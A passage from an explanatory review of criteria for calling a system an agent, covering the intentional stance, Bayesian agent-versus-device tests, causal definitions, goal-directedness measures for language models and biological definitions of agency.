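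The proposal can also suggest experiments. Levin points to simulations in which gene networks show several kinds of learning, and suggests that doctors might be able to train these networks with timed doses of drugs. Biologists usually assume that changing such a network requires altering its parts. If training worked in patients, it would be a practical reason to describe the networks in terms of what they have learned.

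One objection is that how easy a system is to handle depends on who is handling it. Dennett notes that a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. This is a good argument for an informational description, because the sign's meaning to passers-by predicts the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. But it doesn't show that people in Tokyo are harder to persuade, since the owner could write the sign in Japanese. Similarly, an experienced trainer can do things with a pigeon that a beginner can't, and a surgeon with much better equipment than today's might find it easier to rewire the pigeon's brain.

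Levin accepts that estimates of a system's intelligence depend on the observer and reveal as much about the observer's limitations as about the system. This concedes the objection, but a weaker version of the proposal can still hold. Once we specify a handler's skills, tools and time, experiments can show whether training the system takes less effort than rewiring it, though the result is a fact about the system and the handler together.

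The criterion is also of little use for systems that nobody can alter. Astronomers have excellent reasons to prefer Newton's description of Jupiter's orbit, even though they can't change the orbit.

### Behaviour in new situations

Two systems that have behaved identically in every situation so far can behave differently in the next one. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* imagines two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and works through the possible continuations to find the best move. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If the table contains the moves the first program would choose, the two play identically. But if the rules change so that getting three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second keeps making its old moves and loses to any competent opponent.

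Before the rules change, "it chooses the best move for winning" describes both programs accurately and briefly, and using it takes fairly little computation. None of these criteria would show that the description is about to fail for one of the programs. This doesn't contradict the case for MDL, because Grünwald's argument that simpler models predict better applies to future data from the same source, and changing the rules changes the source.

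*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) bases the concept of agency on the intentional stance. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised the serious objection that this couldn't support arguments that an AI system might cause human extinction, because those arguments predict what the system would do in situations unlike any that people have observed. Even if treating the system as pursuing a goal has predicted its behaviour perfectly so far, Shah saw no reason to expect this to continue without further evidence, such as how the system works or what its training tends to produce.

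jbkjr replied that we can require a description in terms of goals to predict behaviour in new situations too. To build such a description, we would want it to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which requires assumptions about the system's internal organisation. Shah agreed. The two of them therefore differed less than it first appeared. The intentional stance can specify what it would mean for the goal description to succeed in a new situation, but knowledge of the mechanism is one of the main reasons to expect that it will.

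People predict strangers in unfamiliar situations all the time without knowing anything about neurons, because they can rely on strangers having brains much like those of everyone else they have met. A defender of the stance could cite these predictions in its favor, but it is much riskier to assume such a similarity for a new kind of machine.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found direct evidence that knowing a model's mechanism helps predict its behavior. They tried to predict which of a language model's answers would be correct on five kinds of task, such as judging whether an item's price was between two limits. Earlier research had identified internal states that represent the important steps in such tasks. The researchers copied these states from a new question into the model while it was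 processing familiar questions that it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the new question, it had probably used its usual method on that question, so they predicted that its answer to the new question was correct.

On familiar questions, this method worked about as well as using the model's own confidence, or slightly better. When the researchers changed the conditions, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, it beat methods that ignored the mechanism by an average of about 14% on a standard measure of how well a method separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The mechanism here was a short account of which internal states stand for what and how the model uses them, not a list of every artificial neuron's activity. So the need to know the mechanism doesn't count against informational descriptions as such, but it is a reason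 to check that the states they mention exist and function as described.

A model can also predict accurately without having learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the positions of orbiting planets, and its predictions were very accurate. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why this happens and compares such a model to Kepler's geometric curves, which predict what comes next without explaining why. Newton's laws lead to the same curves and also apply to the falling stone.

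Even a description that transfers well applies only to some kinds of new conditions. The description "it is trying to win" predicts the first tic-tac-toe program's moves under new rules, but not what its computer will do if someone submerges it in liquid helium. A physical description is better for predicting the effect of the helium.

### When the criteria conflict

| Criterion | Description it tends to favour | A case it decides | A case where it fails |
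| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive accuracy | Detailed dynamical | Everyday psychology beats astrology | Endlessly many curves fit the same hundred points |
| Brevity | Dynamical for a stone; informational for a person who responds to many signs of rain | A parabola beats "it wants to reach the ground" | The two tic-tac-toe programs have the same record |
| Cost of computing | Control, or informational with goals | Choosing a chess move beats calculating trillions of cells | A thermostat can't keep a house warm on a night too cold for its furnace |
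| Leverage for intervention | Thermodynamic for a thermos; control for a thermostat; informational for an animal or a person | Training a pigeon beats rewiring it | Nobody can steer Jupiter |
| Transfer to new conditions | Whichever matches the causes that stay the same | A program that reads the rules copes when they change | A goal doesn't predict what happens in liquid helium |

The criteria can conflict even for one system and one question. Suppose someone wants to know the next move of the chess computer in the Game of Life. The rule for the cells is the most accurate description, but the chess description requires by far the least computation. If a stray pattern is drifting across the grid towards the computer, only the rule can be used to predict what will happen when they collide, because the computer may stop playing chess.

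Minimum description length can trade accuracy against brevity because it measures both in bits, and Orseau and colleagues' Bayesian comparison of agents with devices also weighs fit against simplicity. But there is no natural way to convert hours of computing, a trainer's effort, or the harm from a wrong prediction into bits. Whoever chooses the description has to decide how much each of these counts, and a gambler and a safety engineer would have good reasons to decide differently.

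## Testing whether "agent" is the better description

Orseau and colleagues turned one of these choices into a calculation. Given a record of a system's inputs and outputs, an observer calculates how probable it is that the system is an agent rather than a device. The result depends on how likely each description makes the recorded outputs, averaged over all the particular goals or rules the system might have. As with minimum description length, this method penalizes flexible descriptions.

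### Devices, agents and Bayes's rule

A device is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output, based on everything the system has received and done so far. The observer doesn't know which rule is right, so they average over the candidates. If x is the record of inputs and y is the record of outputs, the probability of the outputs for a device is

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d d(y|x),

where d(y|x) is the probability that rule d gives to the recorded outputs, and w_d is the prior probability of that rule.

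To describe a system as an agent, the observer picks a goal u and works out the best action for that goal at every step. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes an error with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the error rate either, so they treat every value of ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose there are A possible actions, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the system took the best one on K of T steps. Averaging over ε then gives

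π_u(y|x) = (1/(A − 1))^(T − K) × 1/((T + 1) × C(T, K)),

where C(T, K) is the number of ways to choose K steps out of T. (If several actions are equally good, they share the probability.) Averaging over the goals, with prior probabilities w_u, gives

M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u π_u(y|x).

Before seeing the record, the observer thinks "agent" and "device" equally likely. Bayes's rule then gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

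Orseau and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A triangle moves up, down, left or right. Described as an agent, it has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. Described as a device, it responds only to the contents of the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons) and the direction of its last move. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A deterministic rule picks one of four moves for each context, so there are 4²⁴ such rules, or about 280 trillion.

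Devices can also be erratic, so each context has its own unknown probabilities for the four moves, and the observer averages over these too. If the triangle moved T times in some context, with T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄ moves in the four directions, that context contributes a factor of

3! × T₁! T₂! T₃! T₄! / (T + 3)!

to the probability of the record, and M_d is the product of these factors.

### Ten moves towards a balloon

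Suppose the triangle moves up ten times in the same context, with an empty cell ahead and "up" as its last move. Up is the only best move for reaching the red balloon, and it is never a best move for reaching the other balloons.

For the red goal, K and T are both 10, so the formula gives 1/11. The red goal has a prior probability of 1/4, which makes the total for an agent 1/44, ignoring the tiny contributions from the other goals. The total for a device is 3! × 10!/13!, which is 6/1716, or 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore

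(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87.

"Agent" is the better description here because an observer who uses it has less to learn from the record. An observer who assumes the red goal assigns probability 1/2 to the first move being up and, after n upward moves, (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next being up. For an observer who assumes a device, these probabilities are only 1/4 and (n + 1)/(n + 4).

If the observer had considered 1,000 equally likely goals instead of four, and still only one fit, the total for an agent would fall to 1/11,000 and the probability of "agent" would fall to about 0.03, although the triangle's behavior would be the same. With 26 goals, the two descriptions would tie.

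This penalty is reasonable, because a longer list of goals makes it more likely that one of them fits by chance. But it makes the result depend on which goals the observer considers, as well as on the system. More evidence can make up for a long list. With four goals, "agent" becomes the better description at the third upward move, and with 1,000 goals, at the 75th.

### Circles, walls and balloons

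The table gives the results of the experiments. A description's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the record, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
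| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to the green one instead | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, so even a clumsy route there is good evidence of a goal.

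For the triangle that appeared to switch goals, Orseau and colleagues used an agent model that can switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without switching, the agent model would have scored 92.1 (lower is better), and "device" would clearly have been the better description. The result therefore also depends on which kinds of agent the observer allows for.

The random triangle shows that the method has no way to reject both descriptions. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would yield a negative log-likelihood of only 138.6 over 100 steps, which is better than under either description. A probability of 0.92 for "device" therefore means only that the agent description is slightly worse, not that a device rule describes the triangle well.

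The triangle that follows walls is a less convincing case than it looks. Orseau and colleagues admit it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, and reply that a simple reactive rule explains its behavior. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare the rule with that goal, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals included.

### Planners that count as devices

An observer might try to avoid these choices by considering every rule that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior does this and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs get more weight.

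Unfortunately, one of these programs is a general planner, which takes any goal and works out the best actions for it. A planner combined with a goal is a rule from inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most the length of the planner in extra bits compared with describing it by its goal, however long the record gets. "Device" also stops meaning much, since some devices now choose their actions by planning for a goal.

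Orseau and colleagues consider a speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. A device description then loses weight for the time it spends planning. The agent description has no such penalty for finding the best actions, so nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest squaring the weight of each goal, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. It isn't clear why squaring would be the right correction.

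### AlphaGo's policy network

The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo is entirely reactive. It takes a board position and returns a move without searching through future moves, yet it plays Go at a high level. Saying that it wants to win is much shorter than listing all its parameters. Orseau and colleagues use it to show that there can be strong reason to describe a reactive system in terms of goals.

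*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of intention by Chiappetta and Mahari, meant for managing the risks of AI systems. The lowest level on the test's scale for purpose is a system with no representation of a goal and "purely reactive" behaviour. AlphaGo's network is reactive in the sense that it only maps positions to moves, but its moves serve the same end for a whole game, so a scale that treats "reactive" and "without a goal" as one category has no good place for it.

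The AlphaGo example is informal, though. Calculating a probability for it would require knowing the best move in every position, which is far too much to compute on a full-sized board. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

### If its actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this kind of comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. The ten upward moves show the same problem, because a clockwork toy that can only drive straight ahead would also get a probability of 0.87 if a balloon happened to be in front of it.

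"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The paper's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time.

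```
      +--------------------------------------------+
      v                                            |
mouse's rule <------- slipperiness         cheese placement
      |                     |                      |
      v                     v                      v
    move -------------> position -----------> gets cheese
```

The bottom row of the diagram shows what happens on a single trial. The top row shows what determines each of these things from trial to trial, and an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first changes the second. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it goes right and 30% if it goes left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, going left succeeds 70% of the time instead, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right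 but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The two arrows pointing to the mouse's rule represent the effects of these two changes.

Further experiments show why the mouse adapts. If it gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If its moves no longer affect its position, it also stops adapting to the cheese, which shows that it was adapting because of what its moves achieve.

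By this test, Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful actions), because the training process adapts but the finished policy is fixed. By this reasoning, AlphaGo's network on its own isn't an agent, because it would keep making the same moves if someone changed what counts as winning.

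To guarantee that the test gives the right answer, Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond optimally to every change and that the investigator can change each part of the top row at will. The test merges a person and a robot helper into one agent when they share a goal. Its result also depends on which variables the investigator includes.

Another problem is deciding which variables belong in which row. A reader commenting on a summary of *Discovering Agents* argued that this isn't clear, since a person can change their whole policy in response to a single event. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same mouse can be described without a separate top row, and that the procedure then finds no agent. This is a serious objection because the two diagrams describe the same causes.

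### Measuring goal-directedness

Both tests are easiest to read as giving a yes or no, but later researchers have mostly tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better someone could predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For every level of success that is possible, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then pick whichever of these behaviours, p, best predicts the system. With A possible actions, the score for one decision is the average of

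log p(action | situation) − log(1/A).

Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 nats (0.28 bits), compared with 0.69 nats (1 bit) for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. In this case the score equals the mutual information between the cheese's place and the mouse's move, so a mouse that goes towards the cheese 90% of the time would score 0.53 bits, like the crude temperature sensor. But if the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always went right would still score 1 bit, although its moves would carry no information about anything. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the full score, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal.

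The score depends heavily on what the goal is about. Any system that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where looking for cheese looks the same as wandering about. This seems to show only that some situations provide no evidence either way. Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can distinguish any two of these, for instance by swapping the cheese for another piece, but other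 goals will always fit all the results so far.

A system can also fail because it lacks ability, not because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

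In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, and could measure each block's height as often as it liked with a noisy instrument. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a height when that was its only task, then used the result to simulate how tall its towers would be if it made full use of its abilities. To take an invented example, if random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm, and the model's actual towers 17 cm, its goal-directedness would be 2/3. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little.

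*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a similar fraction, but compares a system's chance of causing an outcome with the highest and lowest chances that any policy in a set would give. If the highest and lowest chances are nearly the same, as they are for someone watching a lottery draw, the system's behaviour is little evidence of what it intends.

These measures all start from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also looked inside a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigated grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly affect the model's performance. But when a grid contained a key and no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key on 17% of its trips, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

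The researchers then trained a separate small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry but roughly showed where the model and the goal were. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. Orseau and colleagues' formula would count all of these as random errors, but many may have been sensible given the model's inaccurate internal map.

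This evidence is only suggestive. Some of the mistakes would match a blurry map by chance. Arghal and colleagues also found that simple changes to the model's internal activity didn't reliably change its moves, so they haven't shown that the model uses the map they found. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents precise, measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" as a problem for mathematicians to work on.

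### Which test detects context-sensitivity

Context-sensitivity alone doesn't make a system an agent on either test. Orseau and colleagues describe a device that turns left at a wall if it was moving up, and right if it was moving down. Its response to the same wall depends on context, but a short table covers everything it does.

Their method does favor a goal that explains responses in many different contexts. Suppose the triangle again makes ten moves that are best for the red balloon and no other, but each in a different context. The total for an agent is still 1/44. A device has to learn what to do in each context separately, so its total is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The probability of "agent" rises from 0.87 to 0.99996, and even with 1,000 goals it is about 0.99. For the same reason, "it looks like rain" was a better explanation than separate rules for clouds, forecasts and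 wet coats.

The causal test detects only sensitivity to what actions achieve, which is one kind of context-sensitivity. The bacterium that swims towards a useless form of aspartate is context-sensitive, but it would probably keep making that mistake for its whole life. The individual bacterium therefore seems to fail the test, although evolution might eventually change its descendants. In a post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, comparing a person who puts on a coat with a species that evolves thicker fur.

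The Bayesian comparison is the better test of context-sensitivity in general, while the causal test better shows whether a system responds to the consequences of its actions. An investigator can also combine the two. For example, if someone moves the balloon behind the clockwork toy and the toy drives straight ahead ten more times, adding the toy's ten moves to the record makes "device" the better description by tens of millions to one.

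## Definitions of agency that follow from each description

The Bayesian and causal tests both start from what a system does, either by itself or when someone interferes with it. Other researchers define agents by how they are organised inside. Van Gelder left open what makes a dynamical system cognitive, and *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* argues that its internal organisation does, not its behaviour. The definition researchers reach depends heavily on the kind of description they start from. Those who start from chemical processes that keep each other going tend to exclude today's machines, while one group that started from information included the electron.

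### Self-maintenance and norms

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) begins by roughly describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. Few people would dispute this description, and the paper draws three conditions from it.

The first condition for agency is individuality, meaning the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A gas in a container fails because the container sets its limits. A desk, a lamp and some paper make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent can't depend on an observer like this, since the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together. But the argument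 seems to show only that some agents must define themselves. A person who does so could still draw the boundary of a robot.

They call the next condition interactional asymmetry: the agent must be the source of its activity. It is surprisingly hard to make this precise. Requiring the agent to supply the energy would exclude a gliding bird, which gets most of its energy from the wind. Requiring changes in the agent to predict later changes in its environment doesn't work well either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move almost identically after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues instead require the agent to modulate its coupling with the environment:

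dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The equations for S and E treat agent and environment alike. The equation for p adds the asymmetry, because the agent's state changes some of the conditions during a limited time T. For example, a diver's leg muscles change the conditions from contact with solid ground to free fall.

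Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a parameter or as a variable, as van Gelder did with the engine's speed. If p becomes a variable with its own equation, the asymmetry may disappear. They reply that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the edge of the cliff, are hard to treat this way, but they would still like a more principled account.

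The last condition is normativity, which means that the interaction must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A planet doesn't meet this condition because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their own tremors, but the tremors don't serve any norm. A kitten lying against its mother has a norm, since it needs to stay warm, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

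The full definition describes an organisation that could produce these properties. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would die out on its own. The network must also adjust its coupling with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. The processes needn't be chemical, and Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity might sustain themselves in the same way. But they exclude systems that only optimise a function someone else has fixed. This rules out Beer and Williams's simulated agent, which is unaffected if it catches the wrong object.

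A candle flame fails this definition because it doesn't adjust its coupling with the room to keep itself burning, though it seems to meet the part about networks, since its burning and its supply of wax vapour and oxygen sustain each other. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, cite Barandiaran and colleagues among those who identify agency with goal-directedness or self-stabilisation, and object that flames, hurricanes and thermostats can be stable too. This objection is unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition also requires adaptive modulation. López-Díaz and Gershenson have a stricter requirement, that an agent adjusts its relation to the environment in anticipation of possible futures. It isn't obvious how much anticipation this takes, since a bacterium that keeps swimming because food has been getting denser is in effect relying on the trend to continue.

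Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes agents as systems in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria. This summarizes well what the definition adds to a dynamical description, which has only events, laws and equilibria.

### Energy, organisation and meaning

In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) ask whether an organism as a whole can cause anything. Its environment or one pathway inside it might determine what it does instead, or the physics of its smallest particles might leave nothing else to explain. They propose eight criteria that together are meant to answer these objections.

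| Criterion | What it requires | What it mainly concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and a state out of equilibrium with the surroundings | Energy |
| Persistence | Lasting through time, which organisms do by constantly rebuilding themselves | Energy |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that starts inside the system | Energy |
| Holistic integration | Parts that depend on each other too much for any one to be the cause | Organisation |
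| Low-level indeterminacy | Microscopic physics that doesn't fix what happens next | Levels of description |
| Multiple realisability | Different microscopic arrangements with the same effect | Levels of description |
| Historicity | A past that explains why the system responds as it does | History |
| Agent-level normativity | Things that are good or bad for the whole system | Meaning |

The thermodynamic criteria for agency provide a basis for those about meaning. A cell needs a membrane to stay out of equilibrium, and the membrane also shelters its chemistry from most of what happens outside. A receptor in the membrane can change shape when a chemical binds to it, which passes on a signal without letting the chemical in. The signal's meaning depends on evolutionary history. Food triggers a bacterium's movement because ancestors that swam towards food left more descendants.

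The criterion of holistic integration relies on context-sensitivity. A bacterium's metabolic state can change how it responds to the same chemical, so Potter and Mitchell deny that the pathway from its receptors to its flagella causes its movement by itself, even though the pathway looks like a simple chain of causes in a controlled experiment. They seem right about the pathway, but it doesn't follow that the whole cell is the cause. An investigator could add the metabolic state as one more component and leave out the parts of the cell that make no difference to the movement.

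Even a simple device can meet the condition of multiple realisability. A neuron may fire if it receives enough spikes within a short period, whatever their exact timing, so Potter and Mitchell attribute the effect to the overall pattern. By the same reasoning, the air temperature causes a thermostat to switch on, since many arrangements of molecules at 18 °C would have the same effect.

Low-level indeterminacy, by contrast, is a very demanding criterion. Potter and Mitchell treat each criterion as necessary, though also as a matter of degree, so a creature in a fully deterministic simulation would not be an agent, however it behaved. People would not be agents either if a deterministic interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. Most biologists would probably not change their minds about whether bacteria are agents if they learned that such an interpretation was true.

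### Controllers with preferences, and minimal modelling

A control description already contains a standard of success, so an agent can be defined as a special kind of controller, as Winning does in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*. According to Barzegar and colleagues, who compare this account with their own, Winning's agents are autonomous control systems with discrete sets of possible inputs and outputs. These agents divide the world into states of affairs, have a perspective on which of these they can control, and use preferences to control them.

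A thermostat has two inputs, "cold" and "warm", and two outputs, but it has no perspective on what it can control, and its only standard is the number on the dial. The Watt governor lacks even discrete inputs, because its arms move smoothly, but that seems an odd reason to deny that it is an agent. Van Gelder's imaginary computational governor could easily have discrete inputs and outputs, and they would not seem to bring it much closer to having preferences.

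Barzegar and colleagues define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. Their definition requires neither control nor preferences. The minimal kind of modelling is sorting incoming data into categories. Such sorting requires more than one degree of freedom (an independent way in which the system can vary), some internal organisation of the data, and an effect on what the system does next.

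Barzegar and colleagues say that an electron could in principle count as an agent if it can categorise its surroundings by its position and spin. They admit that this is counterintuitive, and suggest either raising the threshold for agency or distinguishing levels of it. At successively higher levels, a system's models affect each other, the system takes its own past activity into account, and it simulates situations it has never encountered. They don't count a spam filter as a "Bayesian agent", because it calculates with Bayes's rule but has no degrees of belief. It is presumably still an agent of the minimal kind, because it sorts its inputs.

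They also suggest a hierarchy of systems, autonomous systems and agents, in which Barandiaran and colleagues' definition picks out the autonomous systems. This is hard to reconcile with treating the electron as an agent, because an electron doesn't maintain itself through a network of processes and so could never reach the level of agents.

### From persisting systems to cognitive ones

Vakarelov, in *The cognitive agent*, reaches agents by way of four design problems, each of which arises only for systems that have some solution to the one before:

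1. How can a system persist? Those that do so by regenerating themselves are autonomous systems.
2. How can it act on its environment to persist better? Those that can are active systems.
3. How can it use better information to choose better actions? Those that are able to do this are agents.
4. How can it overcome the limits on its information? The systems that do so are cognitive.

A rock persists because strong chemical bonds hold it together, and an eddy persists because of the shape of the river bed. Neither does anything to keep itself going, so neither comes any closer to being an agent. A cell does, and it may also act on its environment, for example by paddling at random or by releasing a chemical that repels predators. Vakarelov calls the cell a reactive system if it responds to each input with a fixed pattern. Such a system cannot adjust if the environment changes and the pattern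 becomes harmful.

An agent avoids this problem by having two further parts, which Vakarelov calls M and P. M links inputs to outputs, and its states correlate with features of the environment. P changes how M works depending on how well the whole system is doing. Vakarelov imagines a bacterium that can digest two nutrients, one of which has harmful side effects. A control gene (M) switches the cell's metabolism depending on which nutrient is present. Another mechanism (P) responds to the cell's general health and lets the cell digest the harmful nutrient only when it is close to starving.

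Vakarelov accepts that such systems are dynamical systems, but he does not accept that differential equations are the best way to study them, because writing out the equations for even a simple bacterium would be hopeless. In his view, the best description depends on the system's structure. A control description is worthwhile when an investigator can separate the environment's effects on the system from the system's effects on the environment. An informational description is worthwhile when the system has dedicated parts like M and P, although he thinks his imaginary bacterium may be too simple to need one.

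This puts Vakarelov in conflict with the definitions that start from self-maintenance. He needs P to be a distinct mechanism, and sees no use for a separate science of cognition if an organism's functions are too blended to separate. Potter and Mitchell treat such blending as necessary for agency. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly insist that the system as a whole must do the regulating, because a part that enforced a fixed norm regardless of the system's state would be like an outside constraint. A bacterium with a very distinct P would be a clear example of an agent under Vakarelov's definition but a doubtful one under the other two.

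Vakarelov explains the step from agents to cognitive systems by comparing cognition with proving a theorem. A mathematician works through a proof because she can't just see that the theorem is true, and a god with unlimited intellect wouldn't need one. Learning, memory and reasoning similarly compensate for the limits of what an agent can find out directly.

### Agents as patterns in space and time

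All these definitions apply to a system that someone has already picked out. Biehl and colleagues have also tried to find the systems, starting only from the laws of a simple artificial universe such as the Game of Life. In *Towards information based space-time patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Polani, Biehl and Ikegami argue that any way of representing agents must allow for metabolism, movement and counterfactual variation. A fixed list of variables labelled "agent" handles all three badly, because an organism replaces its matter, moves, and might have gone elsewhere or never existed.

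Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks instead for patterns that extend over both space and time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. For one way of dividing a pattern into parts, its integration is

log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ].

The pattern counts as an entity if this value is above zero for every possible division.

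Suppose a square on a grid is equally likely to start on or off, and then never changes. The pattern "on at three successive moments" has a probability of 1/2, as does "on" at any one of those moments. Dividing the pattern into three single moments gives log₂ (0.5/0.125), or 2 bits, and dividing it into one moment and a pair gives log₂ (0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. The lowest value, 1 bit, is positive, so the pattern is an entity. If we add the state of an unrelated square, splitting it off gives 0 bits, so the enlarged pattern is not an entity.

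The example suggests that something can be an entity just by staying the same, so a stone at rest would probably qualify. Biehl notes that soap bubbles are entities but not agents. The thesis also formally defines action and perception, but it leaves out goals, so it can't yet separate agents from everything else. It does make progress towards the definition Barandiaran and colleagues wanted, one that people could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables. The result still depends on the probabilities of different starting states, which somebody has to supply.

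### Fixed, stateful and self-modifying processing

Two systems can behave alike for very different reasons, so in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems into three classes by how each one transforms its inputs. They don't try to define agency fully.

In Class I, the output R is the input I multiplied by a gain α, plus random noise ε:

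R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t).

The gain may change over time, but never because of the input. Anyone who knew the gain could work out the input from the output, apart from the noise. An ordinary resistor is an example.

In Class II, the system applies a fixed transformation T, which may change the input so much that nobody could recover it:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).

A Class II system can also have a memory. Kagan and colleagues' example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received.

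In Class III, the transformation itself changes, according to a rule G that takes account of the system's own output:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t).

Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Class III includes biological neural networks and recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their activity back into themselves.

They simulated a device from each class. The Class III device was a memristor that slowly adjusted the strength and baseline of its input to keep its internal activity near set levels. Under a smoothly alternating input, the Class I device's plot of output against input stayed on two fixed lines. The plain memristor retraced the same loop, a sign of memory, while the adaptive memristor's loop gradually drifted. Raising the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second also made the adaptive memristor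 clearly more sensitive, but not the plain one.

### One thermostat in two classes

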